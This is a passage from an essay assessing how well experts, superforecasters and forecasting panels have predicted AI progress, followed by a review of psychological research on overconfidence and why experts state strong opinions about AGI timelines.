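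AI Impacts asked the same questions again in the summer of 2022, mostly of different people, and this time the forecasts did badly. Nine milestones arrived earlier than the median forecast. None arrived late, but none could have, because Alexander graded the forecasts in 2023 and the earliest date in them was 2024. For eight of the nine early milestones, the researchers had given less than a 10% chance of success so soon. Five were things ChatGPT could do when it came out about three months after the survey, and the median forecasts for those had been between four and ten years.

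AI had already reached some milestones before the survey began. An AI system beat top poker players in 2019, for example, but the median forecast in 2022 was 2027. Respondents might reasonably have assumed that the survey asked only about things AI could not yet do. That assumption can't explain the errors on the five ChatGPT milestones, because nobody had reached them when the researchers answered.

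Alexander argues that many researchers choose a number of years that sounds about right, such as six for something moderately hard, and give the same number whenever someone asks. The median forecast moved by three years between the surveys. It would not have moved if researchers had kept to fixed dates, and it would have moved by six years if they had always given the same number of years. On this account, the researchers of 2016 were partly lucky, because the number they found natural happened to fit the progress of the next few years.

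The researchers also predicted the order of milestones poorly. The correlation between the order they expected and the actual order was only about 0.1 to 0.2, where 1 is a perfect match. In 2016 they expected AI to fold laundry as well as the best humans by about 2021, but it still could not when Alexander graded the forecasts. They did not expect AI to prove theorems fit for top mathematics journals until 2066, while the 2022 respondents said 2037. The proof of the Riemann Hypothesis surely meets that standard, and it came forty years before the first forecast and eleven years before the second.

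### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which lets us compare experts with superforecasters on the same questions. Over four months, 169 people made forecasts about AI, climate change, nuclear weapons and pandemics. The organisers rewarded them for accuracy and for explanations that made other people's forecasts more accurate, according to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. Forecasts closed on 31 October 2022, a month before ChatGPT came out.

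By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had resolved. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* gives the probabilities that each group assigned to four AI outcomes. Three are scores on the benchmarks MATH (competition problems), MMLU (multiple-choice exam questions in many subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long texts). The fourth is a gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which AI systems achieved in July 2025.

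| Outcome | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score achieved on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score achieved on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score achieved on QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

A benchmark score can take many values, so the probability of "the outcome" presumably means the chance forecasters gave of a score at least as high as the one AI achieved. If so, a calibrated forecaster would average about 50% over many questions, because results would be above her median estimate as often as below it. The experts' average of 24.6% suggests that they expected somewhat slower progress than occurred, while the superforecasters' 9.7% suggests that the results badly surprised them.

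Both groups predicted the Olympiad result very poorly. The experts' forecast of 8.6% gives a Brier score of (0.086 − 1)², or 0.84, and the superforecasters' 2.3% gives 0.95, where lower is better. Someone who knew nothing about AI and said 50% would have scored 0.25. The two groups' scores are close even though the experts gave the event nearly four times the probability, a difference that would matter to an insurer pricing a policy on it.

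The other questions don't support trusting the experts over the superforecasters. Across all 38, the gap between the most and least accurate groups was 0.18 standard deviations, too small to rule out chance. The experts did worse on climate technology. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 per kilogram in 2024 and the superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. The experts also expected machines to capture 0.6 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year. The superforecasters expected 0.32 million, and the actual figure was 0.01 million.

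In both fields, then, the experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters did. This made them more accurate about AI and less accurate about climate technology. The AI experts may have seen something that the superforecasters missed, or perhaps people who work on a technology generally expect a lot from it, and AI happened to be the field where they were right. Four AI questions are too few to tell these explanations apart.

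Most forecasters did no better than two simple algorithms, one that predicted no change and another that extended the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was more accurate than a typical individual by about one standard deviation, but there was no evidence that even this beat the trend. The participants' knowledge and effort therefore added little to what they could have learned by extending the trend. This doesn't prove that extrapolation is the best way to forecast AI, because many of the questions, the institute explains, were about rare events, which didn't happen, or about quantities that change slowly. The participants still did far better than educated members of the public, who scored about as well as the bottom 3% of participants.

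These results also give little help in choosing whom to believe about the long term, because the correlation between accuracy on the resolved questions and views on long-term risks was close to zero. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* notes that there is limited evidence that superforecasters' skill extends to technical subjects or distant dates, and that they disagreed with the experts most about AI.

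Forecasters on Metaculus, a website that scores its users' predictions, have done better than chance on AI, though not by a wide margin. Alexander cites an analysis in which their forecasts improved on a simple formula by 0.88 points for AI questions and 1.25 points for all questions. Metaculus studied its own AI record and rejected the claim that it was close to chance, citing a Brier score of 0.207 on yes-or-no questions. That score is better than a coin flip's, but it is about what a calibrated person would get by answering 70% or 30% to every question, so the forecasts are useful but far from certain.

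### Forecasts one year ahead

People who follow AI closely can predict its progress quite well over short periods. In late 2024 and early 2025, the AI Digest, a website about AI progress, asked its readers to predict the best scores on five benchmarks at the end of 2025. Half of the 421 participants expected HLMI by 2030. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares the median benchmark forecasts with the actual scores.

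| Benchmark | Score when the survey opened | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software repairs) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (difficult mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

On RE-Bench, a score of 1 matches a human expert. Two of these forecasts were almost exactly right, two were fairly close, and one was 20 points too low. Forecasting was a little easier than the table suggests, because OpenAI announced its o3 model around the time the survey opened. That model raised the best score on FrontierMath to 24% and on SWE-Bench Verified to about 72%, and participants who answered late could use these results. Even so, these were good forecasts about a year of very rapid change.

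The participants also put the probability that OpenAI would raise its official risk level at 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for model autonomy, and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI raised all three levels. The participants' average Brier score was about 0.26, slightly worse than if they had answered 50% each time. With only three questions, this could easily be bad luck, but it is odd that a group that predicted benchmarks so well showed no sign of skill here. Epoch AI suggests that the participants had less data on real-world effects to extrapolate from.

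Participants who expected HLMI by 2030 did about as well on these forecasts as those who expected it later. The second group did slightly better, but the difference could be due to chance. People who agree about next year's scores can still disagree completely about whether such scores lead to AGI.

### Early results from LEAP

The LEAP panel began in 2025, but AI has already overtaken some of its forecasts. In late 2025 the panel forecast the best score on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of difficult programming problems. The median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed, about five years early.

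The miss was smaller than it looks, because the test had only 15 problems and GPT-5.2 needed to solve just five. One commenter on the institute's post noted that the four leading models had previously solved one problem each, and three different problems between them, or 20% of the test. GPT-5.2 added only two to that total. Still, a forecast of 14% for 2026 means about two problems, fewer than the existing models had already solved between them.

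The writer Benjamin Todd, who joined the panel in August 2025, published a broader comparison, *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, on 24 October 2026. He concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated recent progress most, that AI experts were also too slow, and that company leaders were a little too optimistic. Most panelists, for instance, expected METR's time horizon at an 80% success rate to reach three hours by the end of 2026, and it did so in April.

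Todd also scores his own forecasts. He had expected AI to reach 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030, but it reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. Three of his five formal forecasts are within his ranges so far, though some of those three will not resolve until the end of the year. In the other two, he predicted much slower progress than occurred. If these were 80% ranges, a calibrated person would miss at least two out of five about a quarter of the time, so his record does not prove that his ranges were too narrow.

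We should be somewhat wary of this comparison. Todd decided what to include and how to grade it, and he had argued in 2025 that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030, so the finding that nearly everyone underestimated the pace of progress fits his general outlook. He is also generous to the company leaders. He says that someone who expected their six-month predictions to come true in six to eighteen months would have done pretty well, but eighteen months is three times as long as they predicted. But he admits to large errors of his own, and the Forecasting Research Institute also found that LEAP's experts were underestimating progress. For LiveCodeBench Pro, he gives a score of 53% by the end of 2025, while the institute gives 33% for GPT-5.2, but both are far above the 14% that the median expert expected for 2026.

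He explains one of his errors in a way that probably applies to others. Progress on a benchmark often follows an S-shaped curve, so a rise from 2% to 4% may represent as much improvement as a rise from 10% to nearly 20%. Suppose a score has just risen from 2% to 4% in one step, and each further step doubles the odds of solving a problem. After four more steps, the score is about 40%. A forecaster who adds two percentage points per step expects 12%, so she would think progress had suddenly accelerated, even though the odds were still doubling at each step.

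### The pace of *AI 2027*

*AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, describes an unusually fast route to superhuman AI. Todd reports that its creators estimate events have moved 70 to 90% as fast as they described, though many readers took the scenario for science fiction. It underestimated how much the largest AI company would earn, predicting an annual rate of $38 billion in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning at a rate of about $65 billion.

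This is an impressive result for such an aggressive scenario, even if its creators did the grading. If the pace stayed the same, an event placed two years into the story would arrive after roughly 27 to 34 months. But the results so far cover only the early stages, and the scenario could be right about those and still be wrong about its most dramatic claims, which concern what happens once AI takes over AI research.

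A scenario also doesn't include the probability that all of it will happen. Todd notes that *AI 2027* described the timing its creators considered most likely (their modal forecast), while their median date was later. Someone may think a scenario is the most likely one and still think it probably won't happen, just as 7 is the most likely total of two dice but comes up only one time in six.

### A mathematics problem expected in 2054

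The experts' most striking wrong prediction was about mathematics. In December 2024, AI Impacts surveyed more than 1,000 researchers. According to Todd, their median estimate for when AI would solve a famous unsolved problem, such as a Millennium Prize Problem, was about 2054.

OpenAI claimed in September 2026 that one of its models had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a Millennium Prize Problem about the equations for fluid flow. When Todd wrote in October, nobody had formally validated the result, and he warned that validation could take several years. It would be premature to say that the forecast had failed based on this claim alone.

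The Riemann Hypothesis is on the same list, however, and two organisations have confirmed the proof that Claude helped to produce in November. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers the prizes, waits at least two years after publication before it considers an award. But unless the checks missed an error, AI has done this 28 years earlier than the median researcher expected. Todd also reports that by October AI had solved hundreds of other open problems.

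Forecasters in the LEAP survey had disagreed widely about how likely this was. If the question on the Millennium problems resolves as "yes", an expert who gave 81% will receive a Brier penalty of 0.04 and one who gave 30% will receive 0.49. Todd had put the chance of such a result by the end of 2027 at 7%, which would give him a penalty of 0.86. Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, was one of the few who expected this progress, and Marcus had called his forecast "pure fantasy".

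This result counts against sceptics who thought such problems were far beyond current approaches. It is weaker evidence about when AI will match people at everything, because the researchers could have been wrong about how hard mathematics is for machines and still right about other work. They had made this kind of mistake before, with the milestones of 2016.

### Benchmarks, revenue and jobs

Forecasters have often underestimated benchmark scores, although readers of the AI Digest mostly did not. Forecasters have underestimated revenue by even more. The same readers expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have combined annualised revenue of $16 billion at the end of 2025, but it was $30.4 billion. Part of the error came from the survey, which gave an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion. Epoch AI puts revenue at the end of 2024 nearer $6.4 billion. Many participants expected revenue to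 double or triple, but even tripling from $6.4 billion would have given only $19.2 billion.

Forecasts were too low again the next year. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, according to Todd, but the companies had passed $100 billion by July.

The evidence only partly supports the claim that experts underestimate what AI can do and overestimate what it will change. Hinton was too early about radiologists. A 2023 Open Philanthropy analysis of a Metaculus tournament with cash prizes found that forecasters underestimated benchmark progress but overestimated the growth of computing power and research output and, to a lesser extent, economic indicators. The AI Digest's readers expected 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem, but only about 0.6% did.

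However, the panels predicted AI's effect on jobs better than the famous individuals did. Todd reports that most forecasters expected no large effects on employment or GDP by now, and there have been none. They slightly underestimated everyday use. Most expected AI to assist with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, and it assisted with 5.7%. Overestimates of the effect on jobs come mainly from people who speak in public without stating a probability.

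Enthusiasts can cite AI's benchmark results, and sceptics can say that a technology about to match people at nearly all work should have changed the labour market by now. But slow effects on employment are only weak evidence that the systems lack ability, because companies can take years to reorganise around a new tool, and even a very capable system may need permission, insurance or human sign-off before it is allowed to do a job.

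### How much these results can tell us

Very few forecasts have resolved so far. Suppose every event on a list has a 70% chance of happening, and one forecaster says 70% for each while another says 60%. The first forecaster's Brier score, a measure of error, will be lower by only 0.01 per question on average, while chance typically shifts the difference on each question by about 0.09 in either direction. It would take over 300 independent questions to tell the two apart with reasonable confidence. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) has 38 resolved questions on several unrelated subjects, which is enough to identify a terrible forecaster but not to rank good ones.

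AI outcomes are correlated, because a better language model tends to raise many scores at once. The four XPT outcomes on AI all fell in roughly the top fifth of what the superforecasters expected. A calibrated forecaster would see this about once in 600 tries if the four were independent, and once in five if they were perfectly correlated. The true probability must be somewhere in between, so the superforecasters probably underestimated AI progress in general. But we can't say how strong the evidence is without knowing how closely the four outcomes are linked.

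More data and training will make expert forecasts more accurate. In *AI forecasting two years in*, Jacob Steinhardt scored several sets of forecasts for the MATH and MMLU benchmarks, including his own. He became more optimistic that experts can forecast accurately with a bit of training and the right incentives, and concluded that we should trust such forecasts more than experts' informal statements. This fits the rest of the record, since Hinton and LeCun made their mistakes in talks and interviews, where nobody asks for a probability distribution.

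None of these results scores a forecast of AGI. The closest upcoming test is an XPT question for 2030, on whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will say that AGI exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the domain experts gave it 9%. If he says it does, they will receive penalties of 0.98 and 0.83, a bad score for both groups, although it would depend on one man's opinion. If he doesn't, both penalties will be below 0.01, which would barely distinguish the groups.

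### A test that doesn't need an answer

We can sometimes detect bad forecasting before a question resolves by looking at how people change their minds. *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating*, a 2021 paper by Ned Augenblick and Matthew Rabin, sets out a test that compares the movement in people's probabilities with the reduction in their uncertainty.

Let *p* be an expert's probability today and *p′* her probability next year. A consistent expert cannot expect to move in a particular direction. If she knew that she would give a higher number next year, she should give it now. So the average of the values that *p′* might take is *p*. It follows that

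expected (*p′* − *p*)² = expected *p′*² − *p*²

We can measure her uncertainty by *p*(1 − *p*), which is 0.25 at 50% and zero at 0 or 100%. Its expected fall over the year is

*p*(1 − *p*) − expected *p′*(1 − *p′*) = expected *p′*² − *p*²

The right-hand sides are the same, so on average the squared movement in her probability should equal the fall in her uncertainty. If her probability moves much more than this, she is probably overreacting to news, and if it moves much less, she is probably ignoring it.

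If an expert gives a 50% chance of AGI by the end of 2035, her uncertainty is 0.25 now and will be zero when the question resolves. The squared changes in her forecast should therefore add up to about 0.25 by then, however many times she updates. But suppose her next four annual forecasts are 80%, 40%, 70% and 30%. The squared changes are 0.09, 0.16, 0.09 and 0.16. They add up to 0.50, which is already twice the total she should have expected, but her uncertainty has fallen only from 0.25 to 0.21.

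She may just have been unlucky, because news can point strongly one way and then the other. The equation holds on average, and a perfectly consistent expert could move this much in up to half of all cases. If fifty experts averaged 0.50, luck would be a much weaker explanation, but it would still be possible because they all react to the same news.

The test is strictest for people who claim to be nearly certain. An expert who is 95% sure should expect a total squared movement of only about 0.05, because she has little uncertainty to lose. If she is consistent, the chance that she will ever drop to 50% or below is at most one in ten. If a third of the experts who said 95% later dropped that far, we would have good reason to think they had been too confident as a group, even if we never found out who was right about AGI.

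Sarma and colleagues found that expert surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power have all shifted towards earlier dates for AGI over the past five years. They take this agreement as a sign that the shift reflects something real, but it could also mean that forecasters were repeatedly too slow to learn from surprises. Even a perfect forecaster can move her date earlier several times in a row if progress is repeatedly faster than she expected. But someone who confidently expects the next survey to give an earlier date, without any new information, should already have moved her own date earlier.

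Between January and May 2026, Hassabis changed his AGI forecast from 2031–2036 to 2030 plus or minus a year. We can apply the test to this change only by guessing his probabilities. Suppose he gave AGI by the end of 2030 a 10% chance in January and a 60% chance in May. The squared movement would then be 0.25, while someone starting at 10% should expect only 0.09 in total. A person with consistent forecasts who starts at 10% has at most a one in six chance of ever reaching 60%.

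That isn't strong evidence against him. One in six is not rare, and AI did improve a great deal during those months. He may also have been using an easier standard in May than in January, when he required an AGI to match elite athletes. We know about the contrast because Marcus was looking for inconsistencies and put the two statements side by side. Among dozens of prominent experts, a few will make large revisions even if all of them respond sensibly to the evidence, and critics will notice those revisions.

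## Why experts state strong opinions

Several things may make experts sound surer than their evidence allows, and each calls for a different response. Asking experts privately helps if they exaggerate only in public, but not if they are just as certain in private. Psychologists have tested many of these possible causes, though mostly on students and volunteers rather than on people who build AI.

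Explaining why someone holds a belief doesn't show the belief is false. Brockman has obvious commercial reasons to think text models will reach AGI, but he may still be right.

### Ranges that are too narrow

In *The Trouble With Overconfidence*, Moore and Healy (2008) separated three things that people call overconfidence: overestimating one's own performance, believing that one is better than others, and being too sure that one's beliefs are accurate, which is overprecision. People often make the opposite of the first two errors. On hard tasks, they tend to overestimate how well they did but also to think they did worse than others. Forecasting AGI is surely a hard task, so a general feeling of superiority doesn't easily explain why experts dismiss each other. Overprecision is more persistent. Some ways of asking people about their beliefs reduce it, but Moore and Healy found none that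 makes people systematically too unsure.

Experimenters usually measure overconfidence in estimates by asking people for a number, such as the length of the Nile, and a range they are, say, 90% sure contains it. Yaniv and Foster (1997), in *Precision and Accuracy of Judgmental Estimation*, asked 43 people for 95% ranges on 42 general-knowledge questions. Only 43% of the ranges contained the answer, and no participant was calibrated.

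Experts can be almost as overconfident about their own subject as novices are. McKenzie, Liersch and Yaniv (2008), in *Overconfidence in interval estimates*, tested 43 information technology (IT) professionals and 92 students at the University of California, San Diego. Everyone gave 90% ranges for 20 questions about the IT industry and 20 about the university, so each group was expert on half the questions. The instructions told them to expect about four misses in 40. On questions whose answer was a percentage, the ranges contained the truth 44% of the time when people answered on their own subject and 41% when they answered on the other group's. The middle of the experts' ranges was closer to the truth, but their ranges were also narrower, which offset nearly all of the advantage. On questions about quantities, experts did a little better than novices, with 43% against 36%.

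| Who answered | Subject | Confidence requested | Ranges that contained the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students (Alpert and Raiffa) | Various quantities | 98% | 58% |
| Volunteers (Yaniv and Foster) | General knowledge | 95% | 43% |
| Students and IT professionals (McKenzie and colleagues) | Their own subject, percentages | 90% | 44% |
| The same people | The other group's subject, percentages | 90% | 41% |
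| Auditors, after detailed training (Tomassini and colleagues) | Account balances | 98% | 93% |

The IT professionals are only a rough stand-in for AI researchers, since they were answering questions about existing facts. The AI Impacts milestone forecasts are a closer match, but the evidence from them is mixed, since the researchers' ranges held up well in 2016 and badly in 2022. Those forecasts also pooled many people's answers, which makes a range wider than a typical individual's.

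Yaniv and Foster also calculated how much wider each person's ranges had to be to catch 95% of the answers. If errors followed a bell curve, ranges with a hit rate of 43% would need to be about three and a half times as wide, but the median participant's needed to be 17 times as wide. With 42 questions, a 95% hit rate allows only two misses, so this figure depends on a few answers that were wildly wrong. Small mistakes about the edges of a range can't explain errors that large. People had left out the possibility that they misunderstood the whole question, which is also the cause of model uncertainty.

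If Hassabis is anything like the people in these experiments, his range of 2030, plus or minus a year, should be somewhat wider. Applying the factor of 17 mechanically would be a mistake, because it would stretch his range to 2013 through 2047, and nearly 14 of those years have already passed.

The finding also applies less to yes-or-no questions. In *Overconfidence in Interval Estimates*, Soll and Klayman (2004) found much less overconfidence when people chose between two possible answers than when they gave ranges. "Will current approaches reach AGI?" is a choice between two answers, so the experiments give us more reason to distrust a narrow range of dates than to distrust a verdict like Brockman's or LeCun's.

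### Feedback that comes late or never

Weather forecasters learn the next day whether it rained, and they are unusually well calibrated. An expert who predicts AGI in fifteen years gets no such quick feedback, and can go a whole career without it. People in the field regularly see benchmark predictions resolve, which would explain why the AI Digest's readers could predict benchmark scores a year ahead but disagreed about HLMI.

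Practice with feedback does not fully correct overconfidence. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *People Are Overly Confident in Their Own Knowledge, Despite Errors*, Albert Mannes and Don Moore found that the more confident people were about an estimate, the less they adjusted it after learning how accurate they had been. Warnings don't help much either. Alpert and Raiffa warned their students that their ranges were too narrow, but the students still didn't widen them enough. The auditors in the table are an encouraging exception, but McKenzie and colleagues point out that the training may explain their results, rather than their knowledge of auditing.

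AI experts also get feedback that they can interpret as support for opposing views. When models that write and run code succeeded, Marcus and Brockman could both reasonably, at least by their own standards, become more confident, and neither had to notice a mistake.

### Why a precise answer is tempting

A forecaster who expects 5% inflation next year could say "5%", "4 to 6%" or "2 to 20%". The last answer is the most likely to be right, but it is too wide to be much use. *Graininess of Judgment Under Uncertainty* (Yaniv and Foster, 1995) argued that people trade accuracy against informativeness, both when they make estimates and when they judge other people's.

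In one of Yaniv and Foster's experiments, people compared two estimates of how many countries belonged to the United Nations in 1987, "140 to 150" and "50 to 300". The experimenters told them the right answer was 159, but 90% still preferred the narrow range, even though only the wide one contained the answer. Yaniv and Foster suggest that people judge an error relative to the precision the speaker claimed. The middle of the narrow range is off by 14 countries, or 1.4 times the width of the range, which most people will forgive. An estimate of "130 to 132" would be off by about 14 times its width and sound foolish.

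"Some time between 2027 and 2090" is a fairly safe forecast of AGI, but journalists and ministers can't do much with it. An expert who says "2030" at least gives them something to plan around. Timing strengthens this incentive to be specific. Yaniv and Foster note that listeners can tell at once whether a forecast is informative, but learn only later whether it was accurate. With AGI, they may have to wait decades to find out.

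The temptation to give an overly precise answer should be greatest for people who know least. Ackerman and Goldsmith (2008) let people choose how precise to be. Those with a fair amount of knowledge could find an answer that was both informative and probably right. Those with little knowledge had no such answer available, and they often gave a precise one that they didn't have much confidence in. A "don't know" option let them avoid doing this. If the evidence about AGI is as thin as the last few sections suggest, nearly everyone is in the group with little knowledge, and they may not feel able to say "I don't know" on a conference stage.

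The philosopher Matthew Mandelkern and a co-author conclude that much of what looks like overconfidence may not be. If someone asks who will win a party's nomination, it is reasonable to name the front-runner, even though naming two candidates would be safer. A person can guess this way without claiming to be certain. On this view, an expert who says "AGI by 2030" may have a sensible credence of 35%.

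This is a good defence of some forecasts. It also fits a result in Yaniv and Foster's experiments, where people asked for 95% ranges did not give significantly wider ones than people told to answer as if a friend had asked in conversation. Perhaps the first group ignored the 95% and answered as they normally would. But the defence doesn't cover statements about certainty itself. When Brockman calls a question "definitively answered", or LeCun says that even a "GPT-5000" will never learn something, neither is offering a best guess among several possibilities. And whatever their reasoning, someone who states 95% confidence in a range that deserves 45% misinforms anyone who relies on the number.

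### Confidence in front of an audience

Experts have a reason to show more confidence than they feel if listeners take confidence as a sign of competence. Price and Stone tested whether listeners do this in *Intuitive evaluation of likelihood judgment producers* (2004). Students compared two fictional financial advisers, one reasonably well calibrated and the other overconfident, who gave probabilities that various stocks would rise. The students tended to prefer the overconfident adviser in all three experiments, and took the confidence to mean that this adviser knew more. According to Wake Forest University, where Stone worked, two thirds would have chosen to hire the overconfident adviser.

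The students' inference has some basis, because someone who knows more should usually give more extreme probabilities. But anyone can give extreme probabilities, and the audience can tell whose are justified only by checking a long record of past predictions.

This preference can lead competing advisers to express more and more confidence. Radzevick and Moore (2011), in *Competing to Be Certain (But Wrong)*, had advisers sell their advice to customers. In one experiment several advisers competed, and in another each adviser had one customer. Overconfidence helped advisers sell in both experiments, but they were more overconfident when they had rivals. Competition had this effect even when some advisers were better than others. *Being An Expert Doesn’t Make You Look Like An Expert. This Does* (2011), citing New Scientist, describes a version in which volunteers earned money by guessing people's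 weight from photographs, and bought advice from one of four others in each of eight rounds. They favored confident advisers, even those with a poor record.

AI experts compete for attention, staff and money, so at least some of this probably applies to them. But unlike the advisers in these experiments, they have a reputation among colleagues, who may be harder to impress. Exaggeration is probably also safer for them, because their customers can't check their answers as quickly. Customers in the experiments could check eight times in an afternoon, so an adviser who was wrong about someone's weight was caught straight away.

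Van Zant (2021) tested whether advisers believe their own exaggerations by comparing them with people who made judgements in private. The advisers purposely inflated their confidence, which suggests that experts can sound more certain in public than they are. We can't infer from this how large the gap is for Wang or Marcus.

### Audiences that don't mind uncertainty

Other experiments suggest that experts are wrong to fear sounding uncertain. *Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?* (Gaertig and Simmons, 2018) reports 11 studies in which 4,806 participants received advice about an uncertain event and then rated it or chose between advisers. Participants thought less of advisers who said they were "not sure", but did not mind those who gave a range of outcomes or a probability, or who said that one event was more likely than another. Chicago Booth's *Why Uncertain Advice Might Be Better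 Than Overconfidence* adds that most participants who had to choose between two advisers chose the one who expressed uncertainty. The one exception was "probably", which people disliked when an otherwise confident adviser added it.

In a follow-up, Gaertig and Simmons (2023) had advisers give a numerical forecast with or without a confidence interval, a range likely to contain the true value. In all but one of the studies, participants were at least as inclined to follow the advice when it came with the interval, and sometimes clearly more inclined. Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues found a similar result for factual claims in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (2020). Giving a numerical range around a figure, such as the number of unemployed people, reduced trust in the figure only slightly, while saying vaguely that it might be higher or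 lower reduced trust more.

These results don't necessarily contradict Price and Stone's, because the two studies made different comparisons. Price and Stone's students chose between two advisers who both gave probabilities, and preferred the one whose probabilities were more extreme. Gaertig and Simmons compared advice that admitted uncertainty with advice that admitted none. Listeners may dislike an adviser who seems not to know much, but not mind one who seems to know how uncertain the world is. If so, they will respond badly to "I'm not sure whether LLMs will get there" and well to "I've looked at this closely, and I'd put it at about 60%."

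However, what experts believe an audience prefers matters more than what it actually prefers. Experts who expect to lose listeners by saying 60% will avoid saying it, even if that expectation is wrong. They also usually reach the public through journalists and social media, where people share posts about scientific findings less often when the posts express more uncertainty. For example, AAAI respondents called something "unlikely", but the headline read "dead end".

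### Who gets quoted

Even if no expert exaggerated, the experts we hear from could be unusually confident. Suppose that 50 out of 1,000 researchers are nearly certain about AGI, and that journalists are ten times as likely to quote any one of those 50 as any other researcher. About a third of the quotations will then come from that 5% of researchers.

The best-known evidence comes from politics. For *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), the psychologist Philip Tetlock collected tens of thousands of forecasts over about two decades from 284 people who commented or advised on political and economic trends for a living. He found that the experts the media consulted most tended to be less accurate than their lesser-known colleagues. Experts who explained everything through one big idea also did worse than those who drew on many, but they make better media guests because they tell a clear story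 with few qualifications.

A correlation like this can arise because producers pick confident people, or because people become more confident once producers keep inviting them. We don't know which explanation fits most experts, but Marcus seems to fit the first, because he has been making roughly the same argument since 1998, long before most people had heard of him.

Tetlock's result may not fully apply to AI. His experts were mostly commentators, whereas several of the most-quoted people in AI are famous because they built something that works. Their fame is some evidence of skill, but at building rather than forecasting. Hinton's mistake about radiologists shows that someone can be good at the first and still get a forecast wrong. Selection could explain why a few well-known people make flat statements while the surveys show a much wider spread of probabilities, but so could exaggeration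 in public.

### What decades of dismissal can do

Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published *Why are deep learning technologists so overconfident?* (2022) a few months before ChatGPT came out. They grant that every field has selfish reasons to promote itself, but think many deep learning researchers sincerely believe their inflated predictions because of the field's culture and history.

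One reason experts state strong opinions is a belief that all problems are alike, so that a new kind of problem needs only new training examples. A researcher who believes this won't ask whether success with images is evidence that AI can predict who will commit a crime. Narayanan and Kapoor think it is very weak evidence. Another reason is resentment. Most of the ideas behind deep learning were in print by 1986, but computers were too slow and data too scarce to show what they could do, and for decades other researchers said that neural networks would fail. The people who persisted turned out to be right. When someone now tells them that a task is impossible, they assume that person is another uninformed outsider.

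The essay also accuses the field of treating doctors or social workers as people who label data rather than people who understand the job, and of declaring a problem solved once a model does well on a benchmark. Machine learning first made money from advertisements and product recommendations, where mistakes do little harm, so its developers had little experience of the rare cases that delay self-driving cars. Finally, Narayanan and Kapoor think constant talk of AGI shifts the expectations even of researchers who don't fully believe it.

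They see a kernel of truth in each of these attitudes. Deep learning is more general than earlier methods, for instance, and its critics were often wrong. They think the error is in extrapolating from this. The essay originally said that even top researchers were surprised to learn that deep learning is bad at predicting the future. They later called this oversimplified and said that researchers are surprised by how low the best accuracy is for predicting social outcomes, and by how hard it is to beat simple statistical methods.

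Narayanan and Kapoor support their account with examples and some studies of how developers work, but they don't test whether researchers who hold these attitudes are worse calibrated than those who don't. Events since 2022 also support the researchers' views more than the essay did. Narayanan and Kapoor answered Sutton's argument for general methods by saying that his examples, including language, were narrow areas with clear right answers. One reader objected at once that language as a whole is nothing like chess. The reader meant this as a criticism of hype, but if language is broad, the later success of LLMs means that Sutton's argument applies more widely than Narayanan and Kapoor allowed.

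The part about resentment is the most convincing, partly because the researchers we hear from are mostly the ones who succeeded. Suppose that 100 researchers each devote their careers to an unpopular method, and five of the methods eventually succeed. Critics told all 100 that they would fail, and were right about 95 of them. But the five who succeed become famous, conclude from their own experience that critics can't be trusted, and train the next generation.

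### Does this apply to sceptics too?

LeCun worked through the decades when most researchers dismissed neural networks, and he is now sceptical of LLMs. The experience may have taught him to trust his own judgement against the majority, which would explain the strength of his view but not its content. Neural-network researchers, in turn, brushed aside objections from Marcus that they later had to work on. Each time a new model shows a limitation he described, it confirms that he was right not to give in.

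Sceptics also have something like a central belief, that success in one area doesn't carry over to others. Someone who believes this won't be swayed much by any particular result, just as an enthusiast isn't swayed by any particular failure. AI developers may know too little about what a social worker does, and cognitive scientists or philosophers may know too little about what happens inside a training run.

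The criticism that experts read too much into benchmarks applies least to sceptics, who are usually the ones pointing out that doing well on a benchmark is different from doing a job. But sceptics can make the opposite mistake of treating a failure in a current product as an inherent limit of the method behind it.

### Brooks's seven errors

The roboticist Rodney Brooks, who is sceptical about fast AI progress, listed seven ways of thinking that lead to mistaken predictions (Brooks, 2017). He begins with the futurist Roy Amara's saying that we overestimate a technology's effect in the short run and underestimate it in the long run. His example is GPS, which the US military nearly cancelled several times before it came to be used in telephones, farms and power grids. He also complains that people imagine future AI as magic, with no limits that anyone could argue about, and that they picture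 it arriving, as in a Hollywood film, in an otherwise unchanged world.

Two of the errors he describes concern what we infer from a machine's performance. When a person tells us that a photograph shows people playing Frisbee, we assume that she also knows what shape a Frisbee is and whether it is edible. The image-labelling systems of 2017 could produce the caption without having that knowledge. Words such as "learn" and "understand" encourage the same mistake, since each covers many human abilities and a machine may have only a small part of one.

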